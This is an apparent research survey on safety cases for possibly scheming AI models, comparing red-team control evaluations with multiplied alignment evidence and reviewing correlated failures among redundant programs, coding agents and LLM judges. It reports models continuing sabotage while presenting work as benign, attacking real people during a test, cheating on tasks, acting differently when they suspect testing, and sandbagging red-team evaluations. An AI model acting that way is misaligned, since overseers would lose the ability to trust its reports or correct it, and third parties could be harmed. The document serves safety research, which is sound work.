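# Red-team bounds and independence assumptions in safety arguments for deceptive AI models

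## Two ways to argue that a possibly deceptive model is safe

*Scheming* means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Developers cannot reliably determine a model's goals from its parameters, so a company that wants to deploy a capable model must use indirect evidence to argue that it is safe. A scheming model could distort some of that evidence. There are two main ways to make the argument. The first gathers several kinds of evidence, each of which makes disaster less likely, and multiplies the probabilities. The second assumes that the model is hostile, has people and other models try to defeat the company's safeguards as it might, and treats their measured success rate as an upper bound on the risk.

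Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split scheming into three elements. The model has goals that differ from the intended ones, it conceals them, and it plans to behave well under observation and act on them when detection is unlikely or the gain outweighs the risk. The goals can be anything the model has a reason to hide. Earlier writers used "scheming" for a strategy that a model adopts during training. Balesni and colleagues extend it to goals that a model picks up later, during a task, because largely the same safeguards apply.

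### Why a clean test result is ambiguous

Unlike a steel beam in a load test, a scheming model has an incentive to pass a safety test. A well-behaved model passes too, so the value of a pass depends on how often a scheming model would fail. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that the model is scheming, and suppose a scheming model would pass nine times in ten while a well-behaved one always passes. After a pass, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9%, which is barely lower. If scheming models passed only one time in ten, a pass would lower the probability to about 1%. The developer sees the same clean result in both cases and cannot tell which applies without knowing how often scheming models pass. Nobody has a set of confirmed schemers on which to measure that rate.

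The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, writes in *Investigating models for misalignment* that testing whether a model *will* misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing whether it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The tasks included safety research that the models could quietly spoil, such as work to reduce self-preservation in an AI model. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. But the researchers acknowledged that they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, or that waits for some other trigger.

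UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round of testing, which used 297 scenarios and newer Claude models and again found no unprompted sabotage. The testers added a harsher condition, in which the model took over a task where sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work as benign while its private reasoning showed otherwise. Real deployments may rarely produce this situation, so the result is weaker evidence about what a model would start on its own. But it shows that a model that didn't sabotage anything in the main test can still hide sabotage it continues from earlier steps.

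Balesni and colleagues list three reasons why a scheming model might not take a staged opportunity for misconduct, or "honeypot". It may recognise the staging. It may believe the opportunity is real but judge the risk of being caught too high. Or it may act on only a tiny fraction of real opportunities, say one in 10,000. Such a model would have about a 97% chance of misbehaving in none of 297 scenarios, run once each, but would act about five times over 50,000 opportunities in real use. More realistic tests make staging harder to recognise, but they don't help catch a model that acts so rarely.

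Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, a problem researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Souly and colleagues built a realistic test environment in which, on ordinary coding tasks, the best of the models they checked could distinguish it from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still recognizable as tests, and the models in UK AISI's later round could also reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. This is partly because companies probably do not yet give models many of the high-stakes jobs that the tests involve.

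Recognising a test apparently changed what models did in one small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a few days' work on one environment, and cheating on a task is much less serious than scheming. Anthropic's own figures also suggest that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that inspection of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals tied this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how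 far, or in which direction, the awareness shifted the model's behaviour. Testers can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal it either, since Anthropic noted of the earlier Mythos 5 that such awareness is "not always verbalized".

Bad test results are less ambiguous than good ones, which are weaker evidence the more likely the model is to have faked them. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence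 of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

### Safety cases and the two factors of risk

In a hypothetical deployment, an engineering company gives an AI agent access to its private code. The agent fixes bugs, writes tests and runs commands, completing several hundred tasks a day, far more than the staff can review. The company fears that the agent will send confidential source code outside the company.

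Before switching on the agent, the company could write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that six industries in the United Kingdom already use such documents, and they apply the practice to AI. In their version, the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%. So the company has to specify what counts as harm, where the agent will run and for how long before any evidence can support the argument.

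The evidence comes in two broad kinds. *Alignment evidence* supports the claim that the agent does not have harmful goals. It comes from behavioural tests, inspection of the agent's internals and its training record. The other kind is evidence that the *control measures* work. These are safeguards around the agent that are meant to prevent harm even if it is scheming. Here they might be a second model that checks the agent's actions, limits on what it can reach, and human approval for consequential steps. The company tests them with a *control evaluation*, in which a *red team* of people and models plays a scheming agent and tries to get the code out. The *red-team success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed.

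The risk from scheming then has two factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(scheming) × P(harm given scheming)

This equation is exact and needs no assumption about independence, because the harm in question can happen only if the agent schemes. Balesni and colleagues write it with three factors, splitting P(scheming) into the probability that a model *can* scheme and the probability that it *will* if it can. They offer it as a way to organise the reasoning and warn that any actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated with current methods. Their classification of arguments, applied to the engineering company, looks like this:

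| Kind of evidence | Factor it lowers | What the company would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the ability to scheme | P(scheming) | The agent cannot work out that hiding its goals would serve them, or cannot act on the idea |
| Alignment evidence from behaviour and internals | P(scheming) | The agent leaves staged chances to leak code alone, and is not doing so for show |
| Alignment evidence from training | P(scheming) | The training lacked the features that researchers have linked to scheming |
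| Tests of the ability to do harm | P(harm given scheming) | The agent could not get the code out even with no safeguards |
| Control evaluation | P(harm given scheming) | The red team, playing the agent, seldom or never gets the code past the safeguards |

Suppose the company estimates P(scheming) at 5% from its alignment evidence and uses the red team's 2% success rate as P(harm given scheming). Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.1%. Using the control evaluation alone means setting P(scheming) to 1, which gives a risk of 2%. Since no probability exceeds 1, that figure is an upper bound whatever the agent's goals are. If the company has badly misread the agent and the true P(scheming) is 50%, the real risk is 1%, which is ten times the multiplied estimate but still under the bound. However, a 2% risk may be too high. To reach 0.1% without alignment evidence, the safeguards would have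 to cut the red team's success rate by a factor of twenty, which would probably require a slower agent and more staff to watch it.

The 5% also needs support. A company would normally get this figure by combining several tests, but it can multiply their error rates only if the tests have *conditional independence*, meaning that passing one test doesn't make a scheming agent more likely to pass the next. Balesni and colleagues write that there is little agreement on how to make a strong argument from alignment evidence, and in a safety case they would currently use it only to support arguments about ability or control.

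Even if the company sets P(scheming) to 1, its argument still depends partly on the agent's honesty. A red team will often instruct or further train the agent itself to carry out the attacks. If the agent deliberately underperforms in that role, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. Balesni and colleagues therefore require, for any control argument, that testers draw out the full ability of the models involved.

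### Two teams and a judge

Building on earlier work on AI control, Balesni and colleagues propose a repeated contest between two teams. A single round of attacks would not prove much, since the people who designed the safeguards might also have chosen which attacks to try. In the engineering company, a *blue team* would describe the safeguards and argue that they would stop a leak even if the agent were trying to cause one. The red team would argue the opposite. It would list the safety properties it thinks the agent could violate, suggest evaluations that would reveal the most important violation, and propose an attack strategy.

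The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair, and the judge then rules on it. The judge accepts the proposal only if the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, the suggested evaluations are a good way to detect it, and the attack is fair. Otherwise, the red team must make another proposal. If the judge accepts, the red team runs the evaluations and the judge weighs the results. If the safeguards fail, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. Otherwise, the teams move on to the red team's next proposal. The rounds stop when the red team has no proposal left that the judge will accept, and the company can then deploy the agent with the latest safeguards. The red team can keep making proposals after deployment, and a serious one may lead the judge to pause or restrict the agent's use.

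The result depends heavily on which attacks the judge considers fair. A red team that gives its imaginary agent every administrator's password will beat almost any safeguard, and the company will learn nothing about the agent it has. The company will also learn little if the judge rules out any attack more inventive than those today's models have tried, because the safeguards will then pass.

A red team whose employer wants to launch a model has a financial reason not to look too hard for flaws. Balesni and colleagues suggest basing part of its members' pay on the size of the flaws they find, keeping their pay independent of the company's success, and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. They would also consider withholding the details of successful attacks from the blue team, so that it builds general defences rather than only fixing the flaws those attacks exposed. They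 call the incentives an open problem and say that the overall process has not been extensively tested in practice.

Even a well-run contest ends only because the red team has run out of acceptable ideas. To conclude anything about the agent from this, we also need *red-team competitiveness*, the assumption that the red team is at least as good at causing the harm as the real model would be.

### Origins

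Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed control evaluations in December 2023. Redwood's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* sets out the standard behind them, which is that safeguards should prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a model is misaligned and tries to subvert them. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments into four classes: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. They expected developers to move through the classes in that order as models grew stronger, and they specified that a control argument should assume the *best* strategy available to the model. In *AI Control Safety Cases* (2025), Korbak and five colleagues worked through a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that writes software inside a company. The sketch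 aims to show that the agent has at most a 1% probability of leaking sensitive data, and it uses the red team's success rate as the upper bound. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it among the papers from which its survey begins. Developers' own risk reports date from October 2025, when Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that combined evidence about the model's goals, its abilities and the safeguards. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview followed in April.

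A developer who multiplies evidence from several tests has to believe that a model able to fool one of them would not automatically fool the others. A developer who assumes the worst and relies on a red team has to believe that the model would not find an attack the red team missed. Both beliefs are hard to check, and the choice between the arguments depends on which belief is better supported.

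## Probability theory: when separate lines of evidence can be multiplied

Suppose two monitors watch the engineering company's agent for attempts to send out source code, and each misses one attempt in ten. The chance that both miss the same attempt is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

This equation holds for any two monitors. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 to get 1% replaces the second monitor's conditional miss rate with its ordinary one. That is correct only if a miss by the first monitor gives no information about whether the second will miss the same attempt. If the second monitor misses everything that the first one misses, the pair misses 10% of attempts, the same as the first monitor alone.

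The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 10^-10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

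Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little correlation can make the smaller figure far too low. A one-in-a-thousand chance of some flaw that defeats all ten techniques would raise the probability of harm to about 0.001, ten million times the independent estimate. The individual failure rates would then hardly matter, and the developer would mainly need to estimate the chance of the shared flaw. Dung and Mai compare the weaknesses of seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many are shared.

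### Ten clean tests

The same problem affects evidence about whether a model is scheming at all. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the probability that the model is scheming divided by the probability that it is not. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. After a clean test,

new odds = old odds × P(clean, if scheming) / P(clean, if honest)

where an honest model is simply one that is not scheming. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. With several tests, a developer can multiply their separate likelihood ratios if the tests have conditional independence, among honest models as well as among scheming ones. The tests don't have to be independent overall. Two good tests will usually agree with each other, because both respond to whether the model is scheming.

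Suppose the prior chance of scheming is 10% and half of all schemers hide well. Each test comes back clean with probability 0.95 for an honest model or a good hider, and with probability 0.2 for a poor hider. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are honest, 50 are good hiders and 50 are poor hiders. After one test, about 855 honest models, 47.5 good hiders and 10 poor hiders have a clean record, so the chance that a model with a clean record is scheming is 57.5 / 912.5, or 6.3%. After ten clean tests, about 539 honest models, 30 good hiders and practically no poor hiders remain, so the chance is 30 / 569, or about 5.3%.

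A developer might know only that a scheming model passes a single test with an average probability of 0.575, halfway between 0.95 and 0.2. The developer would then give each clean test a likelihood ratio of 0.575 / 0.95, or about 0.605. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.0066. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the developer would put the chance of scheming at about 0.07%, which is too low by a factor of about 72.

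| Clean tests | Actual chance of scheming | Chance if the developer treats the tests as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.0005% |

The schemers' average pass rate of 0.575 applies only to the first test. Of the schemers that pass once, 83% are good hiders, so the group passes the second test 82% of the time. After three or four tests, nearly all the remaining schemers are good hiders, which pass exactly as often as honest models do. The likelihood ratio of another clean result is then close to 1, so the odds settle at 50 good hiders to 900 honest models, and further tests of the same kind can't change them. More tests also increase the risk of false alarms, and an honest model has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one in ten tests.

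The chance of scheming after a clean test record depends almost entirely on what fraction of schemers hide well. These tests can't measure that fraction, because good hiders and honest models produce the same results. A clean record could lower the chance of scheming to 0.1% only if fewer than one schemer in a hundred hid well.

### Why separately built safeguards fail on the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. To protect aircraft and other critical systems against programming errors, they had separate teams write versions of the same program and ran the versions side by side. Contrary to what many had hoped, the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that such versions do not necessarily fail independently, even if the teams have no influence on each other.

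Their argument needs only one new quantity. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task which would fail on a particular input x. Later authors call θ the *difficulty* of the input. Now choose two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. On any given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so for a *known* input the failures really are independent. But in use the input varies too. Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

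P(both fail) = E[θ²]

where E means the average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Substituting this gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the average failure rate squared, which would be the probability that both programs fail if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance of θ, is never negative, so assuming independence gives too low an estimate unless every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

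An invented example in *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates how large the variance term can be. A system handles five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses, so independence would predict that two programs fail together on 0.00336% of them. The actual figure is 0.37%, 110 times as much. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because almost all of them come from inputs that most programmers would get wrong.

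The ten-test example follows the same formula, with schemers in place of inputs and passed tests in place of failures. A schemer's chance of passing each test is 0.95 or 0.2, with an average of 0.575 and a variance of 0.141. The probability that a randomly chosen schemer passes two tests is therefore 0.575² plus the variance, or 0.471. If the tests were independent, it would be 0.331.

Assuming independence can cause a large error even when the average failure rate is low, because the size of the error depends on the variance in difficulty across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 uses and decide by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable, it took seventeen. They also showed that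 adding programs can make a vote less reliable if there are inputs on which most programs fail, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

### When different methods do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different method of development, with different programming languages or testing procedures, for instance. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B. For a given input x, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

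P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, the joint failure rate can be lower than the estimate that assumes independence.

Suppose the engineering company's agent could leak code in two equally likely ways. Monitor A misses 19% of leaks of the first type and 1% of the second, while monitor B misses 1% of the first type and 19% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, so assuming independence gives an estimate of 1% for leaks that both miss. But if the monitors err independently within each type, they both miss only 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, of leaks, about a fifth of that estimate. Under the same assumption, two monitors with A's miss rates would both miss 1.81% of leaks.

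This is a good reason to combine methods with different weaknesses, but a developer can't assume that it has found such a pair. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They did expect two different methods to beat a single method used twice, provided the methods are equally reliable on average. Without that condition, a monitor with unusual strengths may still be a poor second choice because it misses too much overall. The formulas also describe averages over the many programs a method might produce, so any particular pair may be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that engineers must measure how far two versions fail together rather than assume it.

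### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face the same problem with pumps, valves and sensors. When several components fail for one shared reason, they call it a *common-cause failure*. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits that reason into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. In one example, two pressure sensors take their readings through the same tap. Solids plug the tap, and both sensors fail to detect high pressure. The plug is the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Rausand notes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, the same software or the same maintenance staff.

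The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model. Each component fails with probability p when it is needed. A fraction β of its failures come from shared causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest are independent. For two components,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 and independent failures contribute 0.00000081. The total is about 0.0001, roughly 100 times the independent estimate of 0.000001. Even if only 1% of failures had a shared cause, the total would be about 11 times that estimate.

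Adding a third component makes the probability that all of them fail independently a thousand times smaller, but the probability of a shared failure stays at 0.0001. As in the ten-test example, adding more components of the same kind soon stops helping. To reduce the risk further, the engineers have to remove a coupling factor, for example by giving each sensor its own tap.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component, when it may disable only two out of four. Analysts of American nuclear plants mostly use finer models that account for partial failures separately, and they estimate the parameters from records of real equipment. A developer estimating β for tests of scheming would have no such records, but could at least list the coupling factors that might make several tests fail together. Evaluation awareness is an obvious one, because an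 AI model that can tell it is being tested may pass many behavioural tests that look different to their designers.

### Accidents and adversaries

The formulas above assume that failures have causes without intent, such as a plugged tap, because they average over cases that occur at a fixed rate regardless of the safeguards. An adversary, however, can study the safeguards and then choose a case that defeats them.

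Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show that the value of redundancy depends on the threat. Their example is the internet's address system, which relied on thirteen root servers and worked as long as one of them did. Fires and floods at distant sites are nearly independent, so the chance that such accidents disable all thirteen servers is extremely small. Physically attacking all the sites would take almost thirteen times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who found a software defect present in every server could break into all of them with little more effort than it takes to break into one.

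When failures are accidental, the joint failure rate is the average of θA(x) × θB(x), weighted by how often each case x occurs. An adversary who knows the safeguards puts all the weight on the case where this product is largest. In the five-input example, two programs fail together on 0.37% of ordinary uses, but an adversary who could choose the input would pick the one with difficulty 0.7, and both would fail 49% of the time.

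For the two monitors with opposite weaknesses, the probability that both miss a leak is 0.19% whichever type the agent chooses. For two monitors like A, that probability would be 1.81% if the types were equally common, but 3.61% if the agent used only the type they are worst at detecting. Different weaknesses therefore help even more against an adversary than against accidents, as long as the developer knows all the types of attack. An attack of an unknown type might defeat both monitors.

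A scheming model could act as either kind of cause. If it happens to be good at concealment, it resembles the good hiders in the ten-test example, whose skill affects every test without any search for a weak point. If it works out what the tests have in common and adapts to them, it is an adversary. Developers can also unintentionally turn some poor hiders into good ones by retraining every model that fails a test until it passes. If this happened to all the poor hiders, passing all ten tests would leave the chance of scheming at the original 10%.

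Shared error can also affect the engineering company's risk estimate of 0.1%, the product of a 5% chance of scheming and a 2% red-team success rate. Both factors may be wrong for the same reason, since an agent that conceals its goals in alignment tests may also sandbag for the red team. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is deceiving the company in both ways, and that in this case the true figures are 50% and 20%. The overall risk is then

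0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1.09%

or eleven times the company's figure. Averaging each factor separately before multiplying would give only 0.36%, because it leaves out the covariance between the two errors.

### The case for multiplying

A developer can still multiply probabilities if it chooses the right ones, and it can often do this by dividing the cases into types. In the ten-test example, the tests are independent among good hiders and among poor hiders, though not among all schemers. Multiplying within each group and then adding the results gives the correct 5.3%. Littlewood and Strigini propose the same procedure for network intrusion detection systems. An analyst sorts attacks into types narrow enough that at least one detector performs about equally well on every attack within a type. The covariance within each type is then zero, so the analyst can multiply the miss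 rates.

If the analyst doubts even that, a weaker result requires no independence assumption. Two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one does. Monitors A and B together therefore miss at most 1% of leaks of either type, because for each type one of them has a miss rate of 1%. This is a tenfold improvement on either monitor alone, and it holds even if their errors within each type are completely correlated or the agent chooses the type. A developer with reliable figures for each type can therefore claim some benefit from a second safeguard without having to argue about correlation.

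Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities can apply to a deliberate attack, even one that happens only once. The attacker knows what it is going to do, but the system's owner has to make a decision without knowing, and probabilities can express the owner's uncertainty. They expect the numbers to be rough, and they regard statistical extrapolation as close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. They think the main benefit is that an expert's assumptions are set out where other people can question them. For example, a developer who writes down 0.07% after ten clean tests has to show a likelihood ratio for each test, and a critic can then ask whether some schemers pass all ten.

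Correlated tests still provide evidence. The ten tests cut the chance of scheming roughly in half, from 10% to 5.3%, so a developer who ignored them because they were correlated would overestimate the risk. When Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs in the 1980s, the programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, but combining them still improved reliability on average. A different kind of evidence can reduce the estimate further. Suppose the company adds an inspection of the model's internals that honest models pass 95% of the time and good hiders pass only half the time. If the model passed one inspection, the chance of scheming would fall from 5.3% to 2.8%, which is lower than the original tests could ever bring it.

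All of these calculations require error rates for each type of case, but testers often publish only an overall average. Littlewood and Strigini found this was common in evaluations of intrusion detectors and asked for results by category of attack. For scheming, the categories are uncertain, so a careful developer would add one for schemers that pass every available test as often as an honest model does. If the developer gives that category a prior probability of 1%, clean results from those tests can't bring its estimate of scheming below about 1%.

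## Experiments on whether separate safeguards fail together

The formulas for correlated failure need numbers to be useful, and the best-known early experiment to supply some used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program for a simulated missile defence system. The program read radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

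The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

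Programs written at two universities 3,000 miles apart also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. The California program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They did not blame the specification, since researchers had already corrected it during an earlier experiment.

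### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent multi-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked without a disciplined process, that the problem was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own project at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

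Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, and the Los Angeles team had not published the failure data needed to check for this. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also rejected independence after testing 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. This strongly supports Knight and Leveson's finding because the NASA programs were developed with a method close to the one the critics recommended.

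In Knight and Leveson's data, letting three programs vote cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, and they had not claimed that multiple versions are useless. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut the average to about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

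Testing may be unable to show whether safeguards fail independently at the reliability aircraft need, around one critical failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments. A developer with a risk threshold of 0.1% has an easier target, provided there is something suitable to test.

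### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents. They varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Out of a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

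Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three, but this probably overstates the benefit. A single bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all individual failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and nearly a third of the possible trios failed on some inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across a much wider range of tasks. They used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of instruction. After discarding programs that failed basic checks, they ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number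 expected by chance. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did.

Nogueira and colleagues then combined programs by majority vote. Reliability, measured as the share of cases in which every test passed, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped a little, varying the instructions hardly helped, and no combination beat the best single model.

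The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying error. A developer who saw only the test results might have mistaken these patterns for many different weaknesses. The chance baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the measured overlap comes from hard tests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

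### Models that check other models

Safety cases often rely on one model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. For a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and designs. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

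Models' errors are also correlated in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one of the 15 answered correctly.

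Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. The formula approaches 1/ρ as *k* grows, so an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items that divided those people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the panel also had only about two effective votes when choosing the better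 of two answers.

Better judges still tend to err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each chose the better of two answers with 91–93% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. If the engineering company used two monitors with an 8% error rate and that correlation, both would err on about 4.8% of cases, rather than the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. The second monitor would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

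Judges of very different strength shared far fewer errors. The correlation between a leading model and a small one averaged 0.07. This may explain why Nogueira and colleagues found that their strongest models failed less like the others, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. Strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share, but they may still fail on the same hard cases as each other. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong judges from different companies were right 93.3% of the time.

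Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the average correlation. In some of their experiments, errors became concentrated in a small group of judges. The average correlation could then fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested part of the idea that looking inside a model gives evidence with different weaknesses from its written answers. They asked 15 models that anyone can download whether claims were true, and also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the answer from a model's internal activity. In written answers, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were slightly more correlated than those of the written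 answers (0.28 against 0.25).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but had little consistent effect on how many false claims both accepted. The experiment compared one model's written answers with another's, and did the same for probes. A safety case would more often combine evidence from the behaviour and internals of a single model, and the correlation between these could be higher or lower than the figures here.

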